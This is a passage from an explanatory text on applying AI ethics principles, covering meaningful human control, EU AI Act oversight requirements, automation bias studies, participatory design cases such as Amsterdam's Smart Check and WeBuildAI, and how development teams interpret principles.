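The same person must both know the system's limits and accept responsibility for its use. If programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commander's responsibility, and the commander accepts that responsibility but overestimates the weapon, nobody meets both requirements. The benefits office would have the same problem if its data scientists knew the error rate for parents but its caseworkers, who sign the letters, did not.

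The two conditions lead to requirements like these for the office. The figures are again illustrative.

| Condition | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking | Relevant facts change the score and irrelevant ones do not | In at least 190 of 200 pairs of invented applications that differ in one fact, the scores behave as expected |
| Tracking | Staff can add a relevant fact that the model lacks | In 20 trial cases, the office opens no investigation until an official has considered the added fact |
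| Tracing | A named official understands the model and accepts responsibility for its use | The official can state the error rates for the main groups and has signed the decision to use the model |
| Tracing | This official has the authority and time to act | In an unannounced drill, the official suspends the model within one working day |

The 200 pairs can only test reasons that somebody has thought of, so the office should add new pairs after complaints. *Meaningful human control* (2021) also proposes that a person's responsibility should be proportionate to their ability and authority to control the system. Without this requirement, an office could satisfy the table's third row by getting a junior employee to sign.

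Designers should also be careful about asking people whether they feel in control, since the feeling may be mistaken. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) therefore combines questionnaires with measurements of how drivers behave when they share control with an automated car.

### A stop button and two seconds

An operator might supervise a delivery vehicle from a control room, with a stop button and an alarm that sounds two seconds before the vehicle would hit something. This setup nominally lets a person monitor the vehicle and intervene.

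Suppose trials show that operators need one second to notice the alarm, three to understand the picture on the screen and half a second to press the button. They need 4.5 seconds in total but have only two. They could save time by pressing the button at every alarm without looking at the screen, but connecting the alarm directly to the brakes would be faster. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention almost the same case, a person who pushes a button by reflex when a light comes on, as an example of someone who is in the loop but not in control.

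The operator therefore adds nothing to tracking, but the vehicle could still satisfy that condition by itself if it reliably braked for children and not for plastic bags. It fails the tracing condition if the company relies only on the operator, who may understand the vehicle perfectly but has no chance to use that knowledge. It could pass if the manager who accepted the two-second warning understood the consequences and was prepared to answer for them. Aviation already works in a similar way, since pilots in a split-second emergency defer to the collision avoidance system by default, although they can override it.

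At 50 km/h the vehicle travels about 28 metres in two seconds and 63 metres in 4.5 seconds. If its sensors can't recognise an obstacle more than 28 metres away, the company could fit better sensors or limit the speed to about 22 km/h, minus a margin for braking. Otherwise the vehicle has to brake by itself, and the company should stop counting the operator as a safeguard.

Milder time pressure can also do harm. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making Under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images with AI advice. Wrong advice overturned an initially correct estimate in 7% of cases. Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent, but it made them more severe.

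If the delivery vehicle hits somebody, investigators will find an alarm, a button and an operator who didn't press it. The operator, as the nearest human, may then take the blame for a failure over which they had little control, and this protects the technological system. Elish (2019) named this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

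*Moral crumple zones*, a newspaper column about the idea, applies it to the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots in an Air France accident and the safety driver of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The Uber case is less clear than the term suggests because the driver had been looking at a phone, but an operator who deserves some of the blame can still receive too much of it. US investigators criticised the driver's inattention and Uber's failure to guard against it. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

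An organisation can look for moral crumple zones before anything goes wrong by asking, for each foreseeable failure, whether a competent person with the operator's information, time and authority would prevent it. A caseworker who has never seen the model's error rates cannot know that it flags too many parents, even if the job description includes catching such errors.

### Article 14 and the draft standard

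Article 14 of the AI Act mostly treats human control as monitoring. It requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use (European Commission, *Article 14*). Providers can build oversight measures into the system or identify measures for the deployer to carry out. These measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context.

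The system must enable the people assigned to oversight, as appropriate and proportionate, to do five things:

- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, which is the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
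- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state

Article 26(2) of the Act requires deployers to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 14 requires confirmation by at least two people only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. These people must be competent and must confirm the identification separately before the deployer acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum uses where they consider it disproportionate.

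Several of these abilities correspond to tracking and tracing. Understanding the system is half of the tracing condition, and the power to override it lets a person act on a reason the system has missed. But Article 14 concerns what the system enables people to do, and an overseer who is aware of automation bias may still give in to it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes it as an open problem to define when oversight is effective or when an overseer understands a system well enough.

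What counts as "a safe state" depends on the system. A stationary robot arm is usually safe, but a benefits model that stops halfway could leave hundreds of applications waiting. For the benefits office, a safe state might mean that every unscored application goes to a caseworker and every payment continues.

A European draft standard, prEN 18229-3, covers many of these gaps. The German standards body DIN published the draft on 7 August 2026 and invited comments until 7 October. The contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists separate clauses on the reaction timeframe, on cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, and on overload and conflict. It divides oversight into retrospective review, intervention after an alert and continuous monitoring.

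These headings cover problems faced by the operator who has two seconds to react. A standard's clause on reaction time, for example, could require the company to measure how long operators need and compare this with how much warning they get. A clause on overload could limit the number of vehicles per operator.

The draft also has one clause on awareness of automation bias and another on testing for it. The testing clause is the more important addition because a test can produce a number. Disregard, override and reverse also have separate clauses. In the benefits office, disregarding a flag could mean deciding without it, overriding it could mean changing the file's status to "not selected", and reversing it could mean closing an investigation that has already begun and releasing the payment. Software might easily let a person disregard or override a flag but not reverse it, and reversal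 matters most to a claimant whose payment is late.

### Whether overseers catch errors

Training does not seem to be enough. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of them received error-free recommendations, while the others received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

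Reviewers scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians who received error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those who received flawed advice averaged 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

These averages probably understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because the group with flawed advice still received good advice on three cases. No group worked without AI, so the trial can't show whether physicians do worse with an unreliable assistant than with no assistant.

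Overseers can also fail by ignoring good advice. *Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, 2026) pooled six simulated studies in which more than 300 clinicians read scans, heart traces or endoscopy videos. The clinicians recorded a diagnosis, saw a simulated AI's advice and then made a final decision. The AI was about 80% accurate in five of the studies.

When the AI contradicted them, clinicians changed their diagnosis only 28% of the time. If they had been right and the AI wrong, they kept the correct diagnosis four or five times as often as they gave it up. When the AI was right, they still kept their error about twice as often as they corrected it, although the seven orthopaedic specialists who looked for spinal fractures usually accepted correct advice. These ratios come from the paper's table. The pooled figures in its text differ somewhat but show the same pattern. Average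 accuracy rose by 2 percentage points according to the abstract and 3.5 according to the results section.

Cabitza and colleagues also report that only 28% of reliance was "appropriate", which they classify as poor. This figure is less alarming than it looks, because when the clinician and the AI were both right from the beginning, the measure counts the case as appropriate only if the clinician then became more confident. A doctor who was right and already certain could not become more confident, so the case lowers the score. The AI agreed with the clinician's first opinion in 73% of cases, so the confidence rule affects most of the data.

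Whether doctors form an opinion before seeing the AI's advice may explain much of why the doctors in Pakistan followed bad advice while the clinicians in Cabitza's studies resisted good advice. Cabitza's clinicians had to give their own opinion first, whereas the doctors in Pakistan could read the AI's before deciding. Asking for a first opinion probably protects people from bad advice but also leads them to reject some good advice. A hospital would need to know which mistake is more common with its own system, and which is more harmful.

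Gaudeul and colleagues, mostly at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether oversight prevents discrimination. They recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who each chose between two applicants for a job or a loan 12 times. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums or decided how much borrowed money to repay, and the professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

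Of the professionals, 460 decided without recommendations. Another 474 received recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The other 477 received recommendations from a generic model that used both attributes and favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned this group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were about equally likely to follow either model. Those who decided alone favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair model, while the generic model led to discrimination against women and Italians. The fair model did not remove bias by nationality, because the professionals had their own preferences.

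Participants often overrode the models, but not selectively enough to filter out the discrimination. Even when a model rated one applicant two grades higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. The tasks were artificial and the stakes were a few euros, so real recruiters might take more care, but they would also have more applications to review.

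### Green's objection to oversight policies

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies and argues that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. It also argues that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms, because the presence of a human seems to make the algorithms safe. When something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame the person who was supposed to catch it.

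Green proposes institutional oversight instead. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. The public or its representatives would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without their approval.

One reply is that better design can make overseers more effective. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is encouraging, but the ratings came from three other language models,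 so the physicians did better partly because other AI systems had already looked for the errors. If all three had made the same mistake as ChatGPT, the light would presumably have been green.

A person who catches some errors is better than nobody only if the office doesn't relax its other safeguards. Suppose a model wrongly flags 100 applicants and caseworkers clear 30 of them, which leaves 70. If the office, reassured by this review, lowers the threshold so that the model wrongly flags 160, caseworkers who still clear 30% will clear 48 and leave 112, which is more than the original 100 with no review at all.

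A better argument for keeping people involved is that they can hear things the model has no data on, such as why somebody moved three times. Claimants may also want a person to listen to them, even if this rarely changes the result. But these reasons support a right to human review on request much more than they support having an employee confirm every score.

Institutions can fail too. A council might approve every algorithm it reviews, or lack the expertise to question the evidence. But Amsterdam took Smart Check out of use, which no caseworker could have done by reviewing files one at a time.

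Green's objection is strong against any policy that merely requires a human to be present, but weaker against an office that has measured which errors its overseers catch. The office could run a trial with planted errors, like the one suggested for the lender, and share the results before the council votes.

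## Involving stakeholders in deciding what the principles mean

In participatory design, the people a system affects take part in decisions about it. The empirical investigations of value-sensitive design don't require this, since designers can interview people and then decide everything themselves. *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) traces participatory design to projects that researchers and Scandinavian trade unions ran in the 1970s, when workers feared that computers would replace them or make their skills worthless. Designers learned how people did their work, workers learned what the technology could do, and together they looked for alternatives.

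Those workers had the support of strong unions. Welfare claimants who attend a workshop usually lack that support, so their influence depends largely on what the office has agreed to let them change.

### Four degrees of participation

*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four degrees of participation. The benefits office examples are illustrative.

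| Degree | What participants can change | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Consult | The information designers have when they decide | Claimants answer a survey about the letter |
| Include | The choice among options that designers have prepared | Claimants and staff discuss three draft letters |
| Collaborate | The options themselves | Claimants and staff write the letter together |
| Own | The process and its outcome, including whether to build anything | Claimants decide what problem to work on and whether a model should be part of the answer |

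A project can allow more participation in some respects than in others. The office might let claimants write the whole letter but choose those claimants itself and refuse to discuss the model. Delgado and colleagues therefore also ask why a project wants participants, who they are, how they take part and what is open to discussion.

They applied these questions to 80 research papers on AI projects with participatory methods, and interviewed 12 people who had worked on such projects.

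| What the papers reported | Projects (of 80) |
|---|---|
| Participants helped shape the user interface | 80 |
| Project leads chose the participants | 74 |
| The same people took part more than once | 18 |
| Participants helped shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Participants had a say in the model, such as its inputs or thresholds | 8 |
| Community members took part throughout the project | 3 |
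| Participants could rule out AI | 0 |

The zero partly reflects how the researchers chose the papers. If participants had talked a team out of using AI, the team would hardly have published a paper about designing an AI system. Selection doesn't explain why so few participants had a say in the model, which the interviewees mostly blamed on a lack of time and money, and on managers who had already set the goals. One admitted that "participatory" often meant two hours of somebody's time, but thought this was better than nothing.

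### Six workshops at a Geneva hospital

Participants had more time and started earlier in *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues, 2026), which used six one-hour workshops at Geneva University Hospitals to find out what transparency people wanted from medical AI. The 31 participants were 11 health professionals, 11 people in technical, administrative and similar jobs, 3 medical students, and 6 patients, caregivers or parents. Between 20 and 29 attended each session, mostly in small mixed groups.

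The first workshop began without a definition of transparency. Participants wrote on sticky notes what they liked and disliked about AI and what would make it transparent. All 29 who completed the initial questionnaire had used AI, but 13 had never come across the idea of AI transparency. The researchers sorted 275 comments into themes. The largest theme, with 82 comments, covered regulation, misuse of data, jobs and the environment. Smith and colleagues' survey used a fixed list of features, so it could not have revealed such a theme unless Smith and colleagues had thought to include it.

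In the second workshop, participants sorted possible requirements into essential, useful and accessory, without considering feasibility. The researchers had taken 26 candidates from the AI Act, a Swiss government standard and a Stanford transparency index, and kept 18. Most participants (84%) rated being able to request human review of an automated decision as essential, and 68% gave the same rating to each of explaining the main factors behind an output, documenting the training data and stating the model's confidence. The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests that 25 people took part, 21 of whom considered human review essential.

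Human review is a form of human control rather than transparency, because patients can get it without learning anything about the AI. Some participants mentioned it in the first workshop, before they had seen any list. The panel wanted it most, and the hospital would have missed this if it had kept to a textbook definition of transparency.

The third workshop introduced five scenarios, from a chatbot that informs patients to a system that recommends treatment. For each requirement in each scenario, participants rated from 1 to 10 the minimum transparency they would need to accept the system. In the fourth workshop, they heard a briefing of up to 20 minutes on how AI explanations work and where they fail, then rated everything again. The table shows these second ratings.

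| What the AI does | Mean of all 18 requirements | Human review |
|---|---|---|
| Informs patients | 6.54 | 7.6 |
| Summarises documents for clinicians | 7.18 | 7.7 |
| Decides who is seen first | 7.44 | 9.0 |
| Proposes a diagnosis | 7.68 | 8.8 |
| Recommends treatment | 7.71 | 8.2 |

On average, participants wanted more transparency the more deeply the AI intervened in care, although the last increase was only 0.03 points. Demand for human review, however, was highest for triage. Perhaps people expect a doctor to be involved in treatment anyway, whereas a triage system might decide by itself who has to wait. None of these differences is reliable, because individual ratings varied widely, typically with a standard deviation of 2 to 4 points.

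The briefing raised the mean ratings by at most 0.25 points. Bjelogrlic and colleagues conclude that teaching people about AI is no substitute for making it transparent. That may be right, but the briefing lasted only 20 minutes, and participants had already rated the same items, so they may have repeated their earlier answers.

The last two workshops dealt with specifics, because a demand for 7.7 out of 10 gives designers little guidance. In the fifth, lawyers answered the panel's questions about liability, consent, medical secrecy and the limits of legally required explanations. The researchers then drafted solutions, some based on the lawyers' answers, such as notices about data handling and stronger external audits.

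In the sixth workshop, eight subgroups each rated every solution 0 (unacceptable), 1 (needs rework) or 2 (satisfactory). Of 151 evaluations, 79 led to acceptance without change, 44 to further discussion, 26 to rework and 2 to rejection. One of the rejected proposals was to record the AI's involvement in the prescription or care plan, a record that an auditor would probably want. A right to contact a human scored lower in the scenarios with the highest stakes, because participants doubted that the hospital could provide it. In the second workshop, they had been told to ignore such doubts.

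The panel influenced the agenda, since the researchers planned the later workshops around what emerged in the first. It had less influence over the solutions, since participants proposed only four of them. The process therefore falls somewhere between including people and collaborating with them. The hospital has not yet built the accepted solutions into its AI tools or measured whether clinicians then rely on those tools more appropriately.

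The panelists were volunteers from one hospital and were probably more curious about AI than most patients. They also stated preferences about hypothetical systems, and someone who calls human review essential in a workshop may never request it. Bjelogrlic and colleagues accept these limits and recommend that other hospitals copy the method rather than the numbers.

### An algorithm that holds a vote

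Participants in Geneva produced requirements that developers would still have to interpret. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) wanted people to shape the algorithm more directly. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers deliver surplus food from shops to organisations such as food pantries. Employees chose the recipients by hand, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. Sending food where people needed it most could mean longer drives, so somebody had to decide how to weigh need against distance.

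Each participant answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two recipients should get a donation. The recipients differed in distance from the donor, poverty rate, income, access to food, size and how recently they had received something. A computer then fitted a model to the participant's choices. The model multiplies each of these factors by a weight and adds up the results, so a simple one might be:

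Score = poverty rate in % − deduction per mile × distance

Suppose a volunteer prefers pantry A, 2 miles away in an area with 10% poverty, to pantry B, 6 miles away in an area with 35% poverty. Four extra miles must matter more to this volunteer than a poverty rate 25 points higher, so the deduction is more than 6.25 points per mile. Answers to other questions narrow the range. People's answers aren't perfectly consistent, so the method assumes that the value they attach to an option varies around a typical level, and finds the weights that best fit all their answers.

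For every donation, each person's model ranks the possible recipients, and a Borda count combines the rankings. With three options, the top-ranked recipient gets 2 points, the second 1 and the third none. The next table adds pantry C, which is 9 miles away in an area with 45% poverty. For simplicity, the table uses a single model for each group, with invented deductions.

| Group | Deduction per mile | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Borda points (A, B, C) |
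|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity staff | 7 | −4 | −7 | −18 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Volunteers | 8 | −6 | −13 | −27 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Recipient organisations | 3 | 4 | 17 | 18 | 0, 1, 2 |
| Donors | 4 | 2 | 11 | 9 | 0, 2, 1 |

If every group has one vote, B wins with 5 points, against 4 for A and 3 for C. Only the donors rank B first, but no group ranks it last.

All but one of the study's participants thought the groups should have unequal votes. Averaging their proposals gave the staff 46 votes out of 100, recipient organisations 24, volunteers 19 and donors 11. With these weights, A gets 2 × 46 + 2 × 19 = 130 points, B gets 111 and C gets 59. The food now goes to A, the nearest pantry, which is in the least needy area, although nobody has changed their mind about need or distance.

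The weights therefore matter as much as the models. The three staff members shared 46 votes and the eight representatives of recipient organisations shared 24, so each employee had about as many votes as five recipient representatives. But the participants chose these weights themselves, mainly because the staff know the whole operation.

Lee and colleagues ran the finished algorithm on 1,760 past donations and compared its choices with the employees'. The Gini index measures how unequally donations are distributed among organisations, from 0 if each receives the same number to 100 if one receives them all.

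| | Employees | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the half of organisations that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The algorithm spread donations more evenly and sent them to poorer areas without longer drives. But this was a simulation, and in practice an employee would choose from the algorithm's top twelve suggestions. The simulation also doesn't show that participation caused the improvement, because the researchers didn't compare the algorithm with one they had designed alone. Choosing recipients at random gave an even lower Gini index of 32, so a method that doesn't reflect anyone's values can distribute donations more equally than busy employees do.

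The evidence that participation changed people's views is more direct. Employees discovered that some of them favoured large organisations and others favoured medium-sized ones. They had also assumed that volunteers cared mostly about short drives, but some volunteers' models gave need as much weight as travel time. Most participants came to trust the charity more, although one volunteer trusted it less after seeing how little weight the staff gave to poverty and access to food.

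How the researchers asked about people's values also affected the answers. Besides answering the paired questions, 15 participants wrote explicit scoring rules. One employee's rules favoured poor areas, but her choices between pairs favoured short drives. She eventually picked the model based on her choices because she found it more realistic. Another participant trusted only his written rules, even though they predicted his answers to new questions less accurately than the model based on his choices (76% against 90%). It isn't obvious which method captures somebody's real values, and a designer who uses only one may not notice the difference.

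A fitted model's votes are also still counted after its owner has changed their mind or left. Eight of the 23 models belonged to people who dropped out before the study ended. Delgado and colleagues call such models stale, and one of their interviewees compared modelling people's changing values to hitting a moving target. The problem could become more common if larger systems adopt the method. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests a Borda count for AI systems that combine models from many contributors, although its researchers assembled and ran their own systems centrally. Regular retraining would help, but it would take more of people's time.

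### Tracing a requirement back to a resident

The people most affected by a decision may also want to know what happened to their comments. *From Community Values to AI Design Constraints* (Hosseini, Azarbayjani and colleagues, 2026) develops a way to record this for a planned app in Los Angeles County. The app would estimate a home's wildfire risk from photographs of the home and from weather, satellite and other data, then suggest improvements. When the researchers consulted residents, the app existed only as sketches of its screens, so its design could still change.

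Seven residents attended a 90-minute online meeting in December 2025, and another 23 watched a recording. All 30 completed a survey. The researchers grouped the responses into nine "value dimensions" and recorded the results in an AI Value Map. For each dimension, the map lists what participants said, the design requirements the researchers derived from it and what could go wrong if designers ignore them. These are three examples in shortened form:

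| Value dimension | Evidence from residents | Requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 18 of 28 worried about privacy or data security; one suspected the app might sell data to insurers | Explain data use before the upload, let people delete their photographs, and share nothing without separate consent |
| Authority to act | 19 of 29 named cost as an obstacle, and 11 named property restrictions | List free and cheap measures first, and adapt advice to renters and owners |
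| Fairness | Residents asked about vacant lots, neighbours' vegetation and other shared risks | Explain which neighbourhood conditions affect the score, and test the app in different neighbourhoods |

The map lets an outsider find weak links between evidence and requirements. For example, one requirement is that results be easy to save and share, partly because people who wanted to save and share them were more likely to say they would use the app. But people who like an app will probably like most of its features, so the correlation doesn't show that a sharing button would attract anyone. Without the map, a reader would see only the button and might assume that residents had asked for it.

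The map can't make up for residents missing from the survey. The researchers chose the county partly because of the January 2025 fires, which devastated Altadena and Pacific Palisades, but nobody from either place responded. Only 5 of the 30 respondents had ever evacuated because of a wildfire or had property damaged by one. The researchers also wrote the requirements themselves and plan to refine them with residents later. So far they have only consulted residents, though early enough that residents' concerns could still affect what data the app collects.

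### A client council that rejected the system

Participants in Geneva, Pittsburgh and Los Angeles discussed what an AI system should be like, but clients of Amsterdam's welfare office objected to having one at all.

City staff presented Smart Check to the Participation Council in autumn 2021, explaining the model's purpose, its data and their tests for bias. According to Openresearch Amsterdam, the council objected to variables such as year of birth, to how much personal data the city would process and to the lack of democratic control. In March 2022 it advised the city to stop.

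The city removed age and some other variables but continued with the project. According to the Pulitzer Center, the council stopped engaging with the developers after about six months. The pilot's manager doubted that the council would ever have approved the project and thought there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefits system. Strong emotion about the project would have been understandable, because many Dutch parents had recently fallen into debt after officials in a similar case wrongly accused them of childcare benefit fraud with the help of an algorithm.

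Tests in May 2022 supported the council's fears. The first version of the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The developers corrected this by giving different weights to past cases. In the 2023 pilot, which covered almost 1,600 applications, the model instead wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often.

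The journalists report that in the pilot the model flagged more people than intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed checking. Openresearch Amsterdam says instead that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false alarms, but that the city could not determine whether it discriminated. The alderman responsible stopped the project for that reason in November 2023, and the city council agreed the following April.

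The Participation Council's advice clearly changed the list of variables. It may also have helped end the project, but that is harder to say. The alderman ended the project 20 months after the advice and cited the pilot's results. He also said that other parties would rightly have criticised him if he had continued, and the council's public opposition may have made such criticism more likely. But if the pilot had looked fair, the city would probably have kept the system despite the council's advice.

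Welfare checks remained unfair after the system was rejected, because the city went back to caseworkers, who according to its own analysis were also more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, replied that the council had always called the existing process discriminatory. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with benefits that lagged behind the cost of living, constant demands for documents and officials' distrust of claimants. The city had asked for advice about an algorithm, so these problems weren't on the agenda.

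### Participation without influence

Critics call participation symbolic when people are heard but can't affect the outcome. Elmqvist and colleagues summarise three of the main critiques. In 2022, Mona Sloane and colleagues warned of "participation washing", in which an organisation involves people to make a project look legitimate. Abeba Birhane and colleagues argued the same year that the people most affected should be at the centre of AI development. In 2023, Eric Corbett and colleagues compared participatory AI projects with Sherry Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation, a 1969 scale that runs from manipulation to citizen control. They found that most projects were on the lower rungs, where organisations inform or consult people but don't share decisions.

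Consultation can leave participants worse off than if nobody had asked them, because they lose time and the organisation can cite their attendance as approval. *The Right to AI* (2025) adds that repeated consultation without results leads to fatigue, so people may stay away when their advice could matter. Delgado and colleagues therefore reject the idea that some participation is always better than none. One reply is that even a consultation can change a system, as the removal of age from Smart Check shows. An organisation could make it easier to judge whether advice changed anything by publishing each piece of advice with the organisation's response, much as the AI Value Map connects comments to requirements.

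Some participation is also unpaid work. People who label data, rate a chatbot's answers or report its mistakes improve somebody else's product, often without any say in what it is for. Sloane and colleagues distinguish this work from participation as consultation or as justice. Lee and colleagues paid their participants $10 an hour, and the Los Angeles researchers offered a $20 gift card. Such payments compensate people for their work, but don't guarantee them any influence.

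Unrepresentative panels are harder to avoid, because the people with the most at stake often have the least time. In the Pittsburgh study, all but one of the participants were white, the exception being Asian, and the people who ate the food had no models of their own. The researchers had no contact details for them and relied on staff at the recipient organisations to represent their interests. Such stand-ins can misjudge the people they represent, just as people who weren't on benefits overestimated how far welfare recipients trusted AI.

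Researchers can reply that they use small panels to discover concerns, not to measure how common they are. One resident raised the possibility that the wildfire app could sell data to insurers, and designers can guard against this without knowing how many others share the worry. But a small panel is a poor basis for weighing concerns against each other, as the Pittsburgh participants did when they distributed votes. Researchers can also only discover the concerns of people who take part, so an organisation should recruit people who are hard to reach before adding more who are easy to reach.

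The same argument applies to experts. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), six participants from different stakeholder groups each mapped who controlled the algorithmic system Avola, starting from its entry in a public register. They added missing organisations and connections, and marked questions that the register left open. Staff of civil society organisations concentrated on technical details, governance rules and channels for complaints. Their contributions differed from those of the other groups, so leaving out one group would have left gaps in the map.

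Supporters also argue that participation can lead to technology that designers would not have thought of. Meg Young, who studies how to make AI accountable to the public, writes that the people affected can direct development towards problems they have. *Participatory AI* describes a project in which contributors without formal training helped build translation systems for more than 30 African languages. *Power to the People?* (2022), by Birhane and colleagues, mentions Turkopticon, a tool that lets low-paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform evaluate the people who hire them. In Amsterdam, the digital rights advocate Hans de Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied.

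These examples are evidence that participants can change what gets built, but there is much less evidence that participation makes a system better. *The Right to AI* recommends comparing participatory systems with non-participatory ones on fairness, transparency and trust. The food charity could do this by running the participants' algorithm alongside one designed by experts, and asking people who eat the food to judge the results without knowing which algorithm produced them.

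Even good results would not settle whether participants should be able to refuse a system. Delgado and colleagues don't think every project must hand control to participants, and there are reasons not to give a client council a veto. Its members don't represent everyone who pays for benefits or needs them, and a veto could block a fairer model that might spare some applicants a wrongful investigation. An elected council has a better claim to decide, but Amsterdam's councillors learned of Smart Check only in the month the pilot was due to begin. The city could have given them the Participation Council's advice a year earlier and let them vote before the model scored anyone.

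## How development teams apply principles and settle conflicts between them

*AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (2021) is an early record of how development teams interpret AI principles. Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues interviewed 21 scientists and engineers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, between February and April 2021. Each participant received a summary of the Australian government's eight voluntary AI principles, picked the three or four most relevant to their work and described what they did about them.

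Reliability and safety came up in 19 interviews, transparency and explainability in 18, accountability in 13 and contestability in 8. The government lists transparency and explainability as a single principle, but most participants talked only about explaining outputs. They said much less about transparency, which here means telling people that an AI system is affecting them. When they discussed transparency separately, they often meant publishing code or data so that other scientists could reproduce a result, which does little to help a patient. One participant saw no need for explanations once a system worked most of the time.

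Participants disagreed about accountability. One thought the creators of a technology were as responsible for what happens to it as the people who decide how to use it. Another thought this didn't apply to projects still in research and development, and a third said developers couldn't control whether a system still worked in ten years. Indigenous partners, meanwhile, expected to benefit from taking part in a project, for example by gaining digital skills, as well as from the finished system.

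The participants were volunteers from one research agency, interviewed before chatbots became common, so the study is better evidence of the range of interpretations than of how widespread each one is.

### What has changed since

Companies now take applying AI principles more seriously. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of industry practitioners published between 2019 and August 2025. The earlier studies often found developers who had never considered fairness or explainability relevant to their work. Studies since 2023 describe specialised jobs, internal audits and routine fairness tests, and some companies include good documentation in employees' performance targets.

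But more than 120 of the 161 studies found that practitioners lacked expertise or training, and more than 120 found that companies gave this work lower priority than other AI development. In one study, many practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to argue that their model was fair. The evidence of progress is also fairly weak. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two used controlled experiments, so part of the apparent progress may be that practitioners have become better at talking about ethics.

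Greater commitment would not remove every disagreement. For *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) interviewed 14 people who design or govern AI systems against human trafficking, including police officers, researchers and commercial developers. All of them presumably want to stop exploitation, but an investigator may treat an online advertisement as evidence while a support worker worries about how police attention will affect the person in it. Developers use certain features of escort advertisements as signs of trafficking, but the same features appear in advertisements for consensual sex work, so choosing an indicator also means deciding whom to put at risk. Do-Ngoc and Carmel found that some of these concerns shaped the systems while others were narrowed, postponed or dropped.

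Designers also struggle when they have only one value to apply. For *How Designers Envision Value-Oriented AI Design Concepts with Generative AI* (2026), Sinlapanuntakul, Dangol and colleagues asked 18 designers to choose a value from a list of ten and spend 20 minutes sketching an AI product around it, with help from tools such as ChatGPT. Sixteen had trouble turning the value into something concrete. One wanted to support creativity but asked what that meant "in terms of interactions and interfaces". Some accepted the AI's suggestions because they sounded technically competent, and later realised that they had hardly considered alternatives.

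Most of the designers chose efficiency, which the researchers attribute partly to the influence of AI tools. A simpler explanation may be that the task was to invent a product that helps designers with their work. Participants were also better at recognising harms than at describing what fulfilling a value would mean. A team stuck on "respect for claimants" could start from a harm, such as a parent losing a month's benefit because they were wrongly flagged, and work out what would prevent it.

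### Rating two principles with one scheme

Indicator schemes give teams ready-made questions for checking a system against each principle. The AI Ethics Impact Group, an interdisciplinary group led by the German engineering association VDE and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a foundation, published a detailed scheme in *From Principles to Practice* (2020). It has four levels: values, criteria, indicators and observables. Criteria define when a system fulfils or violates a value. Indicators are questions that help establish whether the system meets a criterion, and observables are the possible answers, ranked from best to worst. The scheme resembles van de Poel's value hierarchy but ends in a grade instead of a design requirement.

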